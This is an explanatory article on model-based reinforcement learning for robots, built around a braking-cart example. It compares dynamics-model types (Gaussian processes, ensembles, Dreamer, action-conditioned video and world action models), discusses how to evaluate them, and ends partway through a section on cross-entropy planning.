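# Model-based reinforcement learning for safer and more interpretable robots

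## What a dynamics model is and why a robot would learn one

In model-based reinforcement learning, a robot learns to predict what its actions will do, then uses the predictions to choose actions or to train a controller. Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score instead of worked examples. For the best-known learned controllers for walking robots and racing drones, engineers instead let the controllers practise in a hand-built physics simulator, then copied them onto the machine. People who prefer to learn the predictions from the robot's own data expect to need fewer trials on real hardware, to keep the robot within stated limits, and to be able to check its predictions before it moves.

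### A cart, a wall and the basic terms

A cart rolls towards a wall at 1.0 m/s and has a brake that can decelerate it at 2.0 m/s². The cart's *state* is its distance from the wall and its speed. At each time step it takes an *action*, either braking or coasting, then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that expresses the designer's goal. The reward might be +1 for every time step in which the cart moves forward and −100 for hitting the wall. The *policy* is the rule that chooses an action based on the state. On a real robot the policy is usually a neural network whose input is sensor readings, which may not capture the full state.

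Rewards can arrive late. Coasting earns +1 a step right up to the point where no amount of braking will help, so the learner has to add up consequences over time. The sum is the *return*. Counted from time step $t$ it is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a collision whose −100 arrives ten steps from now contributes about −63 to the return today. Because the same action does not always have the same result, the aim of learning is a policy with the highest *expected* return, the average over everything that might happen.

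A *model-free* method looks for that policy directly. It tries actions, records the rewards and shifts the policy towards whatever paid, without ever predicting the next state. A *model-based* method uses a dynamics model, a function that takes the current state and an action and returns a prediction of the next state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

For the braking cart, school physics supplies the function. With speed $v$, distance to the wall $d$, deceleration $b$ and a time step $\Delta t$,

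$$v_{t+1} = v_t - b\,\Delta t, \qquad d_{t+1} = d_t - v_t\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,\Delta t^2 .$$

Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a *rollout*. In successive steps of 0.1 s, the braking cart travels 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 m, so it stops after 0.25 m. The textbook formula for stopping distance, $v^2/(2b)$, also gives $1.0^2/(2 \times 2.0) = 0.25$ m.

If the wall is 0.30 m away, a rollout in which the cart brakes at once ends 5 cm short of it. In a second rollout, the cart coasts for one 0.1 s step before braking and hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. The robot can compute both outcomes before it acts. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model by this property, as "reversible access" to the dynamics, which lets a planner return to the same state any number of times and try something else. A real cart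 that has coasted can only continue from where it ended up.

A model-free policy may also learn to brake no later than 0.25 m, but it has to learn this from trials in which the cart brakes too late and receives the −100 penalty. Those collisions have to happen either on the real floor or in a simulator. If a designer instead penalises closeness to the wall, the policy might learn a margin without a crash, but only because the designer has already worked out the margin.

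A robot also needs trials to learn a model, since it has to find out that $b$ is 2.0, but it needs different ones. The cart can measure its braking in the middle of an empty floor and account for the wall only afterwards, when it does the calculation.

The cart is an easy example. Nobody can write down two lines of physics for a legged robot on gravel, so there the function $f$ is usually a neural network fitted to recorded transitions, with errors that the equations above do not have. The meaning of "model-based reinforcement learning" also varies a little. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term for methods that also store a general solution, such as a policy. This excludes a robot that only searches over action sequences in a learned model without storing the result. Most roboticists do not make this distinction. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish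 and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from RWTH Aachen University, lists this kind of planning as one of the main branches of the field, next to "Dyna-style" methods, which train a policy on rollouts from the model.

### What a trial on hardware costs

*Model-based reinforcement learning with neural network dynamics* (Nagabandi and Kahn, 2017) reports that model-free deep reinforcement learning often needs millions of samples, each one time step of experience. How much of a problem this is depends on the robot. For *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), Telrandhe and Sharma assembled a cheap six-motor desktop arm that moves a cube into a tray and back out, and logged the time, joint travel and human help that went into every attempt. An attempt could last 800 control steps, or about 48 seconds. At that rate, a million samples would take 1,250 full-length attempts and nearly 17 hours of motion,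 plus about five seconds after each attempt for the arm to return to its home position.

Failed attempts take up much of that time. In the arm's first unattended session, of ten minutes and 11 attempts, they took up 242 of the 434 seconds of execution, or 56%, and a person had to step in once. In later sessions totaling 51 minutes, the share was 27% under one rule for choosing the next attempt and 36% under another. These samples are small. They also come from fixed policies already trained on human demonstrations of the task, so an arm starting from random motion would presumably do worse.

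Training on a real robot takes time, but wear, breakage and the need for supervision are more serious problems. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes training a small walking robot, the D'Kitty, on a laboratory floor. Because the robot explored at random, people had to tighten its screws and sometimes replace its motors, and in one set-up a person had to stand it up again whenever it fell. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) adds that a real robot cannot practise faster than real time, and that most useful behaviour involves touching things, so a clumsy attempt may break the robot or whatever it touches. Usually a person supervises, ready to stop the robot. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a "human bottleneck" because the supervisor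 keeps training safe, but fatigue, slow reactions and wages limit how long training can run and how many robots can be trained.

### Practising in a simulator instead

Most robotics groups avoid these problems by running the trials in simulation. A modern simulator runs thousands of copies of a robot at once on graphics processors, faster than real time, and a simulated fall damages nothing. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the practice as a series of steps. Engineers build a simulation that contains every variable relevant to the task, make it as realistic as they can, and choose training methods that tolerate the remaining difference from reality. They then train the policy, try it on the real robot, adjust the simulator and train again.

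The tolerance comes mainly from *domain randomisation*. When it is applied to dynamics, the simulator varies physical properties such as object masses, joint friction and contact forces, so the policy has to cope with a range of values that, with luck, includes the real ones (*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, 2026). The results are good enough for commercial use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) counts four-legged walking among the few areas where deep reinforcement learning has produced mature real-world solutions, and names ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics as companies that use it in their robots' control. Researchers typically trained the early walking policies in simulation and put them on the robot with no further learning. Some of that work also fitted models of the motors to data from the real robot and used them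 in the simulator, which is a small piece of dynamics learning.

The simulator is a strong competitor, so a case for learned models has to show where it falls short. One difficulty is choosing how widely to vary its parameters. Suppose the engineers do not know the cart's braking rate and randomise it between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². A policy that is safe over this range starts to brake 0.33 m from the wall. If the real braking rate is only 1.2 m/s², the cart needs 0.42 m and hits the wall. If they widen the range to go down to 0.5 m/s², the policy has to brake a metre away, four times the distance that the actual cart needs. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that a narrow range can miss the conditions the robot will meet, while an overly broad one wastes capacity. A policy that estimates the braking rate from its own recent motion can partly avoid this problem, but only for properties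 that somebody thought to vary.

*World Models* (2026) points out that randomisation changes the numbers in a physics engine but not its equations, so some errors remain whatever range is used. The equations for contact are among the least reliable. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and two surfaces can stick, slip and separate within a moment. Simulators replace this with contact at single points, simplified friction laws or small virtual springs, because more accurate models are slow to compute. Aljalbout and colleagues trace unstable grasps and spurious forces to these shortcuts. They also list faults unrelated to contact. A battery's voltage sags under load, which lowers the motors' maximum torque, yet simulators rarely include the battery. Motors also respond late, and manufacturers hide filters in the firmware.

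Frauenknecht and colleagues conclude that building a fast, accurate simulator with suitable randomisation is laborious, and for contact-rich problems perhaps impossible. "Impossible" seems too strong as a general verdict. *World Models* cites a proof that transfer can succeed without any real-world samples under mild conditions on what the randomisation covers, and Aljalbout and colleagues observe that the simulator does not have to be exact if the policy is robust to the differences. What matters in the end is the *performance gap*, the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and on the robot,

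$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

with $\pi$ for the policy and $J$ for its expected return. A crude simulator can leave this gap small on one task and a refined one can leave it large on another. Nobody finds out which without testing on the robot, so some real trials remain in every version of the method.

### Three claims, and the main worry

A learned dynamics model does the same job as a simulator, but its equations are fitted to the robot rather than written in advance by an engineer. Its advocates make three claims about it.

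The claim about **fewer real trials** is the most developed. Each recorded transition trains the model, which can then generate any number of further transitions using only computation. Frauenknecht and colleagues put data efficiency first among the reasons for the approach, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says model-based reinforcement learning matters because interaction is expensive. In an early demonstration by Nagabandi and Kahn, a real six-legged robot 10 cm long learned to follow paths at speed from 17 minutes of random motion. They also reported that, in simulation, the model-based controller ended up substantially worse than a very good model-free one with thousands of times more experience.

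The claim about **enforceable limits** is based on the idea that a robot that can predict a collision can also avoid causing it. Frauenknecht and colleagues write that a model allows a robot to plan ahead and avoid dangerous actions. They want this to hold during learning as well, when exploration can damage the hardware and endanger people nearby. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is more cautious. It says that such models give earlier warning of danger but do not replace a safety layer, a separate component that checks actions and blocks the bad ones. If the model predicts that the cart needs 0.25 m to stop, the cart still needs a rule that compares this with the distance to the wall and applies the brake in time.

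The claim about **inspectable behaviour** has the thinnest support of the three. It comes from *The Ubiquity and Future of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, an Interconnects essay that Nathan Lambert wrote while he was a doctoral student in the field. He argued that the more structured set-up points towards systems that people can better understand, and that many companies will probably want some such understanding before they deploy anything. He proposed that the robot score each plan under several reward functions and choose the plan whose worst score is highest. This may well make behaviour steadier, but it does not obviously explain it. He also objected to model-free policies because a neural network gives no insight into how it computes, but the same is true of a dynamics model made of neural networks. A person can still read that model's output, such as the cart's five predicted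 positions, and check it with a ruler without understanding the network.

Lambert and the Aachen group, who both work on the methods they recommend, have the same main worry. A planner or a policy in training searches for actions with high predicted return, so if the model predicts a higher return than the robot would actually get, the search tends to find and exploit that error. If a model mistakenly put the cart's braking rate at 4.0 m/s², the best plan according to the model would be to coast until 0.125 m from the wall. Policies trained in hand-built simulators also exploit the simulator's errors, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such policies can be dangerous to the robot and to people nearby.

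It is therefore important to know how uncertain a prediction is. Uncertainty has two sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the system. If the floor is dusty in patches, the same braking from the same speed may stop the cart after 0.23 m on one run and 0.27 m on the next. More data will improve the estimate of this spread but will not reduce the spread. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the system. If the cart has never braked from above 0.5 m/s, its model's prediction for 1.0 m/s is a guess, and a few runs at the higher speed would remove most of this uncertainty.

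*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those that the robot, or its model, now faces. It occurs when a cart goes faster than it ever did in its records. It also occurs when the cart's floor is wet and the brake manages only 1.0 m/s², which doubles the stopping distance to 0.50 m. A model fitted on the dry floor still predicts 0.25 m, and a cart that starts to brake 0.30 m from the wall hits it at about 0.63 m/s. The wet floor is the worse case because the speed and the brake command are both familiar, and nothing in the model's input shows the change. Nagabandi and Kahn saw a mild form of distribution shift when they ran their small robot on carpet and on styrofoam. The controller followed its path best on the surface where its data had been collected.

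## Choosing and fitting the dynamics model

Engineers can use a dynamics model to detect problems only in the quantities it predicts, so they decide what to predict before choosing the kind of function to fit. Both choices affect how much data the robot must collect and what a person can check later.

### What to predict

The simplest target for the model to predict is the *proprioceptive state*, the robot's own measured quantities, such as joint angles and velocities. These quantities are few, they have units, and a person can set limits on them, such as a top speed of 1.0 m/s for the cart. Wheel sensors do not detect walls, but the cart can estimate its distance to a wall by subtracting the distance it has rolled from a known starting distance. This fails if someone leaves a box in the way, because a model of the wheel measurements would predict that the cart rolls smoothly through the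 box.

A camera would show the box, but a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, while the cart's state contains two. Much of the image is also irrelevant to the task, and Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) warn in *From World Models to World Action Models* that a model of raw images may use its capacity to represent lighting, texture and background. A learned dynamics model that works from images, or from a compressed form of them, is called a *world model*. Some world models generate future video. Others compress each scene into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers that a neural network has learned to compute, and predict future latent states instead.

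Zhang and colleagues also describe prediction targets between these extremes. A model can predict how selected points in the scene will move, or which statements, such as "the dish is in the sink", will be true after an action. Points keep the motion visible and leave out the background, but someone has to decide which points matter, which is hard when tasks vary.

For safety, these models differ mainly in where a limit can be applied. In a model of the cart's physical state, "stay 5 cm from the wall" is a condition on one number. A latent state has no entry labelled "distance", although its numbers may have physical meaning. If the model generates video, a second program has to measure the distance in the frames.

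### What a single estimate hides

Suppose the cart brakes from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m/s on an empty floor and measures decelerations of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 m/s². The usual way to fit one number $b$ to these tests is to minimise the squared error:

$$\hat b = \arg\min_b \sum_{i=1}^{3} (b_i - b)^2 = \frac{2.0 + 1.9 + 2.1}{3} = 2.0$$

Fitting a neural network in the same way minimises the squared difference between its predicted next state and the recorded one. The result is a *point estimate*, a single answer with no measure of its uncertainty. With the cart's estimate, the predicted stopping distance from 1.0 m/s is 0.25 m. If the brake performs as it did in the weakest test, the cart needs 0.263 m and hits a wall 0.26 m away. The estimate also doesn't show that every test started at 0.5 m/s or less.

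Many early learned models had this form, including the one used on the small six-legged robot in 2017. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that such networks tend to overfit when data are sparse, as they always are at the start of learning. An overfitted network matches its training data closely but predicts poorly on new data.

### Gaussian processes

Some of the early alternatives were *Gaussian processes*, which return a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) for each prediction. The engineer first states how similar the answers should be for similar inputs. For the cart, that might mean assuming that braking rates vary by about 0.5 m/s² around a typical value $m$, and that starting speeds within 0.2 m/s of each other have similar rates. A *kernel* turns the assumption into a covariance that shrinks as two speeds move apart:

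$$k(v, v') = 0.5^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v - v')^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

The prediction for a new speed $v_*$ then has the mean and variance

$$\mu_* = m + \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} (\mathbf{b} - m\mathbf{1}), \qquad \sigma_*^2 = k(v_*, v_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}_*$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ lists the measured rates, $K$ holds the covariances among the tested speeds, $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds those between the tested speeds and the new one, and $\sigma_n$ is the scatter from test to test. With $\sigma_n = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 0.08 m/s² at 0.4 m/s, in the middle of the tests. At 1.0 m/s it is 0.50, the value the engineer assumed before any test, so the three tests carry almost no information about a stop from that speed.

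This is the behaviour a safety engineer wants, and a Gaussian process needs very little data to provide it, but the method scales poorly. In its basic form, $K$ has a row and a column for every recorded transition, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of transitions. Seventeen minutes of motion at 50 measurements a second would produce a matrix with 2.6 billion entries. Approximations reduce the computation, but Frauenknecht and colleagues treat Gaussian processes mainly as early work, though they note that some safety filters still use them.

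### Probabilistic ensembles

Robots with proprioceptive states now commonly use a *probabilistic ensemble*, a set of $E$ neural networks. Engineers train each network on its own resampled copy of the data, drawn with replacement, so that some transitions appear twice and others are missing. Member $e$ outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state instead of a single value:

$$\hat p_e(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_e(s_t, a_t),\, \Sigma_e(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

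The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the member gave to what actually happened. For a single quantity $y$, and leaving out a constant, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma_e^2 + \frac{(y - \mu_e)^2}{2\sigma_e^2}$$

A member that predicts too small a spread pays through the second term when it misses, and one that predicts too large a spread pays through the first. The best spread therefore matches the scatter in the data, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. Averaging the members gives the ensemble's prediction, a mixture of Gaussians:

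$$\hat p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_e(s_t, a_t),\, \Sigma_e(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

For one quantity, the variance of this mixture splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \sigma_e^2}_{\text{scatter}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_e (\mu_e - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the members' means. Disagreement is an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty.

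The effect shows up on the cart even if each of three ensemble members fits braking rate as a straight line in starting speed, using the two distinct tests left by resampling. At 0.4 m/s, the members predict braking rates of 1.9, 1.9 and 2.05 m/s². At 1.0 m/s, they predict 1.3, 2.35 and 3.1 m/s², giving stopping distances of 0.38, 0.21 and 0.16 m. With the wall 0.30 m away, one of the three predicts a crash, whereas the point estimate gave no crash. If every member also predicts scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², disagreement between members makes up a third of the total variance at 0.4 m/s and 98% at 1.0 m/s.

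An ensemble is less principled than a Gaussian process because its members can all agree on a wrong prediction, as they would on the wet floor. But it can use far more data, and it still predicts joint angles and speeds that a person can plot or limit. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that in long rollouts, the usual method of picking a member at random for each step treats disagreement between members as randomness in the robot, so the rollouts look more random than the robot is. Engineers can instead use the disagreement to decide where to trust the model, but they then have to choose a threshold.

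### Models with physics built in

A network can also learn some terms of an equation whose form comes from mechanics. A *Lagrangian network* for a robot arm with joint angles $q$ learns the inertia matrix $M(q)$ and the potential energy $V(q)$. The laws of motion then supply the accelerations:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot q^\top M(q)\,\dot q - V(q), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot q} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \tau$$

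$\tau$ stands for the motor torques, friction and any other outside forces. Training compares the resulting accelerations, or the torques they imply, with measured ones. Because part of the model is fixed in advance, the network should need less data than one that has to learn everything, and an engineer can check the learned inertia against the arm's known mass.

This helps most with a swinging arm, where inertia and gravity explain most of the motion. It does almost nothing for the cart, because the cart's Lagrangian is just $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ and all the uncertainty about the stop comes from the braking force. That force is part of $\tau$, so someone still has to measure or model it.

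*Sparse equation fitting*, best known through a method called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), produces an equation short enough to read. The engineer lists candidate terms, fits a coefficient for each, deletes the terms with small coefficients and fits again. If the candidates for the cart's braking rate are a constant and the starting speed $v$, the three tests give $b = 1.8 + 0.5v$. A deletion threshold of 0.6 removes the second term and refitting gives $b = 2.0$, while a threshold of 0.4 keeps the term. For a stop from 1.0 m/s, the one-term equation predicts a stopping distance of 0.25 m and the two-term equation predicts 0.22 m. Both equations are readable, but three tests are too few to show which is right. The method also fails when the true dynamics contain a term the engineer didn't list, which is a serious risk where contact is involved.

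Zhang and colleagues describe another approach, which fits a physics simulator to the scene. Engineers reconstruct the scene in 3D, replay recorded interactions in the simulator, and adjust masses, friction coefficients and other parameters until the simulated motion matches the recording. Every parameter has a name and a unit, but the simulator uses simplified contact equations, so the fitted friction coefficient may compensate for errors that have nothing to do with friction.

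### Dreamer's latent model

For robots that learn from images, a common choice is the *recurrent state space model*, the world model inside Dreamer, a series of algorithms published since 2019. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, call it the dominant architecture for vision-based model-based reinforcement learning. Its latent state has two pieces, a memory $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$. The memory is necessary because one image of the cart shows where it is but not how fast it is going. It is updated at each step by

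$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Four learned parts then use it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{representation:} \quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \\
\text{transition:} \quad & z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{observation:} \quad & o_t \sim p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
\text{reward:} \quad & r_t \sim p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The representation part computes $z_t$ using the current image $o_t$, while the transition part must produce $z_t$ without it. The observation part turns the latent state back into an image, and the reward part predicts the reward. A rollout has no new images, so the model runs on only the memory and the transition part.

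Training uses recorded sequences of images, actions and rewards, and minimises

$$\sum_t \Big( -\log p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \log p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t) \,\big] \Big)$$

averaged over samples of $z_t$ from the representation part. The first two terms reward a latent state from which the model can rebuild the image and the reward. The last measures how far the transition part's guess differs from what the representation part computes once the image is available, and this is the term that teaches the model to predict. In the original version $z_t$ follows a Gaussian distribution, while Dreamer's second and third versions use discrete categories.

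Berger and colleagues trained each of their models for a million steps on simulated tasks. The image reconstruction loss is a weakness for safety because it weights every pixel equally. An obstacle that covers 5 by 5 pixels of a 64-by-64 image makes up only 0.6% of it, so a model can leave the obstacle out with little increase in the loss. Some newer latent models do not reconstruct images, or start from a vision network trained on images from the internet. This avoids modeling unneeded background detail, but it also removes the reconstructed image that a person could have inspected.

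### Video models that take actions as input

An ordinary video generator continues a scene from a text description. An *action-conditioned video model* also takes the robot's actions and generates the frames that should follow from them, so different actions can lead to different videos:

$$o_{t+1:t+H} \sim p(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid o_{\le t},\, a_{t:t+H-1})$$

with $H$ for the number of future steps. The main obstacle is data. Video is plentiful, but hardly any of it comes with a record of the actions. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, worked around this with 44,711 hours of first-person video of people handling objects. They first trained a network that compresses the change between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers, from which a second network, given the earlier frame, must rebuild the later one. Those 32 numbers, a *latent action*, stand in for the missing action label.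 Gao and colleagues report that in first-person video they mainly capture what the person is doing, although nothing in the loss separates a moving hand from, say, a door that swings shut by itself.

The video model itself learns by *flow matching*. Training mixes a clean, compressed video $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportion $\sigma$, and the network $u_\theta$ has to predict the difference between the noise and the video:

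$$x_\sigma = \sigma\epsilon + (1 - \sigma)x_0, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| u_\theta(x_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \big\|^2$$

where $c$ contains the known frames and the actions. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Gao and colleagues added a smaller term for errors in the change from one frame to the next. They then replaced the layer that reads the actions and trained the whole model again on recordings from the target robot. The first stage took 256 of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips and the second took 128 by default. A faster version cut the noise-removal steps from 35 to 4, and ran at about 11 frames a second on one chip.

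*Cosmos 3* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes a family of models with 4 to 64 billion parameters that learn three tasks at once. Given clean actions and noisy video, the model predicts the results of the actions (*forward dynamics*). Given clean video and noisy actions, it infers which actions produced the video (*inverse dynamics*). When both are noisy, it acts as a policy, generating actions and video together. The action data total 61,300 hours, of which 67% is human hand and head motion and less than 9% comes from robots.

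To combine data from so many machines, NVIDIA's engineers computed most of the "actions" from the resulting change in pose instead of using the commands sent to the motors. This is practical, but the model then learns what follows a movement rather than what follows a command. For the cart, it is like recording "slowed by 0.1 m/s" when the command was "brake". A model trained on such labels can show what slowing by 0.1 m/s looks like, but it can't learn that a wet floor halves the effect of the brake command, because the label already includes that loss. Training on the target robot's own commands can fix this, provided the recordings include wet floors.

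A person with no training in robotics can watch the output of a video model. But the output contains no force or distance values, so another program must extract them before anyone can set limits on them. The output also omits anything that isn't visible, such as whether a gripper has a firm hold.

### World action models

During 2026, much of this work has moved to *world action models*, which produce the action themselves. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, define them as models that couple prediction of the future with the generation of executable actions. In the joint form, the model receives past images and an instruction $\ell$ in words, and returns future frames and actions together:

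$$(\hat o_{t:t+H},\, \hat a_{t:t+H}) \sim p(o_{t:t+H},\, a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{<t},\, \ell)$$

In the two-stage form, a video generator produces the future frames, and an inverse dynamics model then infers the actions from them. The generator can learn from video without action labels, but its errors carry over into the actions. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that the field has moved to joint designs for this reason, while Lu and colleagues find neither form better in general. In both forms, a new robot may need little data because the video component already has so much general knowledge. Lu and colleagues cite DreamZero, a model that transferred to a different robot with about 30 minutes of recordings.

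The two equations for video differ in whether actions are inputs or outputs. An action-conditioned model takes actions as input, so an engineer can use it to predict what would happen if the cart coasted for another tenth of a second. The joint model outputs "brake" together with a video of the cart stopping, so the engineer can't use it to test a different action. *Cosmos 3* can be used either way because it also trains the forward task, which is predicting video from actions. *Physical AI* describes a related model, Cosmos Policy, that uses predicted outcomes to evaluate candidate actions.

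Many world action models do not produce video when the robot runs. Some pass internal features of the video network to the part that chooses actions, and others predict video only as an extra task during training. Zhang and colleagues count both kinds as world action models, although their definition requires the prediction to be coupled to the action at run time. When NVIDIA's engineers turned *Cosmos 3* into a policy for a robot arm, they left out the step that turns its output into viewable frames, to save time. *MoWAM* (2026) proposes a model that skips the video but still outputs the robot's predicted motion explicitly. This motion is much easier to check against a limit than a picture is, but it does not cover the objects around the robot.

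Even when these systems predict a future, most don't use the prediction again once they have the actions, according to *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026). An obvious check would be to compare the prediction with what the camera then records, and the paper names one earlier system that does this.

| Model class | Data it needs | What training minimises | How it scales | What a person can read or limit |
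|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Few transitions, in measured quantities | Usually the negative log-likelihood, to set the kernel | Poorly, with the cube of the data in its basic form | Next state in physical units, with an error bar |
| Probabilistic ensemble | Minutes to hours of transitions | Negative log-likelihood, separately for each member | Well with data; cost rises with the number of members | Next state in physical units, scatter and disagreement |
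| Lagrangian network | Joint angles, speeds, accelerations and torques | Error in acceleration or torque | Suits arms and legs; contact and friction need extra terms | Inertia, energy and next state |
| Sparse equations (SINDy) | Few but clean measurements | Squared error, with small terms deleted | Poorly when there are many variables or candidate terms | The whole equation |
| Recurrent state space model | Sequences of images, actions and rewards | Image and reward error, plus a transition term | Well; rollouts are cheap | Predicted reward and rebuilt images |
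| Action-conditioned video model | Thousands of hours of video, plus recordings from the target robot | Flow-matching error | Needs data-centre hardware; slow to run | Future video for any chosen action, without units |
| World action model | Video, plus robot recordings with actions | Error in video and actions together | Like a video model; faster if it skips the video | The actions, and sometimes the video that goes with them |

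Based on the table, the models in its upper half are the better choice for a robot that must keep a quantity within a numerical limit, whenever sensors can measure that quantity. Image-based models are necessary when only a camera can detect the danger. A robot can also use both, with an ensemble for its own body and a video model for the scene.

### Choosing the training data

A model learns what an action does only if the data contain cases with and without it. Recordings of experts provide few such comparisons because experts rarely do anything unusual. Gao and colleagues blame such data for video models that barely respond to actions an expert would not have taken. In the worst case, the model shows the gripper picking up the cup whatever the command, because the gripper always did so in the recordings. Data collection for the cart should therefore include braking early, late, gently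 and not at all, from many speeds and on several floors, starting with tests that cannot cause harm.

Failed attempts belong in the data for the same reason. If every recorded grasp succeeds, the model has no example of a cup slipping. The time a robot such as the desktop arm spends on failed attempts can therefore still produce useful data for a dynamics model. NVIDIA's engineers kept failed episodes in the robot data for *Cosmos 3* so that the model would learn what happens when an action goes wrong. They removed failed demonstrations when they later trained the model as a policy.

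Both decisions make sense, since a policy that copies demonstrations should not copy mistakes. But a world action model learns its policy and its predictions from the same recordings. If the last stage of training contains only successes, its predictions will presumably drift towards success too, which is a problem if someone wants to use them as warnings. Including failures may not be enough. Gao and colleagues admit that robots often have a higher success rate in DreamDojo than in reality, and they suggest adding recordings of policies in action, including their mistakes.

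### Why a low one-step error proves little

The standard check on a fitted model is to set aside some of the data, predict each state from the recorded state before it, and average the errors. A bad model can pass this test. Suppose a cart records 10,000 steps of 0.1 s and brakes in only 100 of them. A model that leaves out the effect of the brake is wrong by 0.2 m/s in each of those 100 steps and right in all the others, so its average error is only 0.002 m/s. Reporting the error for braking steps separately would expose the problem.

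Small errors also accumulate over successive steps. If the model puts the braking rate at 2.1 m/s² and the true value is 2.0, the predicted position after one step from 1.0 m/s is wrong by half a millimetre. By the time the cart stops, the error is 12 mm, and it is dangerous because the cart travels farther than predicted. The one-step test doesn't measure this accumulation because it starts every prediction from a true state.

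The held-out data usually come from the same runs as the training data. If all those runs started at or below 0.5 m/s, the test data did too, but a planner can choose 1.0 m/s. Checking the ensemble's disagreement at each step does not fully solve this problem for image-based models. Berger and colleagues found that the predictions of Dreamer's latent model can drift back to familiar situations during a rollout, so the disagreement falls while the predictions become less accurate.

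A stricter test feeds the model's own predictions back into it for as many steps as the robot will plan ahead, and uses actions missing from the training data. Gao and colleagues did something close to this with DreamDojo. They restarted the model from its own last frame, and they recorded a robot patting a toy or reaching for an object and missing. The equivalent for the cart is to make a few full stops from 1.0 m/s in the middle of an empty floor and measure the stopping distances with a tape measure.

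## Choosing actions with the model, and how much robot time it saves

A dynamics model only makes predictions, so the robot also needs a procedure that turns them into actions. Frauenknecht and colleagues sort these procedures into four groups. Two are planning while the robot runs and Dyna-style training beforehand. The other two are *analytic gradient* methods, which differentiate through a rollout to compute how a small change in the policy would alter the predicted return, and *value expansion* methods, which add a few predicted steps to an estimate of the return that the robot otherwise learns from recorded data. Dreamer, which trains its policy inside latent rollouts, uses elements of all of these except planning.

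### Planning by sampling action sequences

At each time step, a planner looks for the sequence of $H$ actions with the highest predicted return,

$$\hat J = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, r(\hat s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

where $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps it plans ahead. Even for a cart that can only brake or coast, a horizon of 25 steps allows 33.5 million sequences. The *cross-entropy method* narrows the search by repeated sampling:

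1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, with a mean and a spread for each step.
2. Draw a few hundred sequences from it.
3. Run each sequence through the model and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Keep the best few, often called the elites.
5. Replace the mean and spread with those of the elites.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several times, then carry out the first action of the best plan.

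Suppose the cart is 1.00 m from the wall and moving at 1.0 m/s. For simplicity, each action sequence is represented by one number, how long the cart coasts before it brakes fully. A plan's score is the distance travelled in metres, minus 100 if the cart hits the wall. In the first round the planner draws coasting times of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 s, and the cart hits the wall in the last two. The best three are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 s, with a mean of 0.6 s and a standard deviation of 0.08 s. A second round drawn from this narrower distribution might range from 0.50 to 0.78 s in steps of 0.04 s. Its best three are 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74 s, and the last of these stops the cart 1 cm from the wall. Further rounds would bring the cart even closer, because the score doesn't reward leaving a margin.

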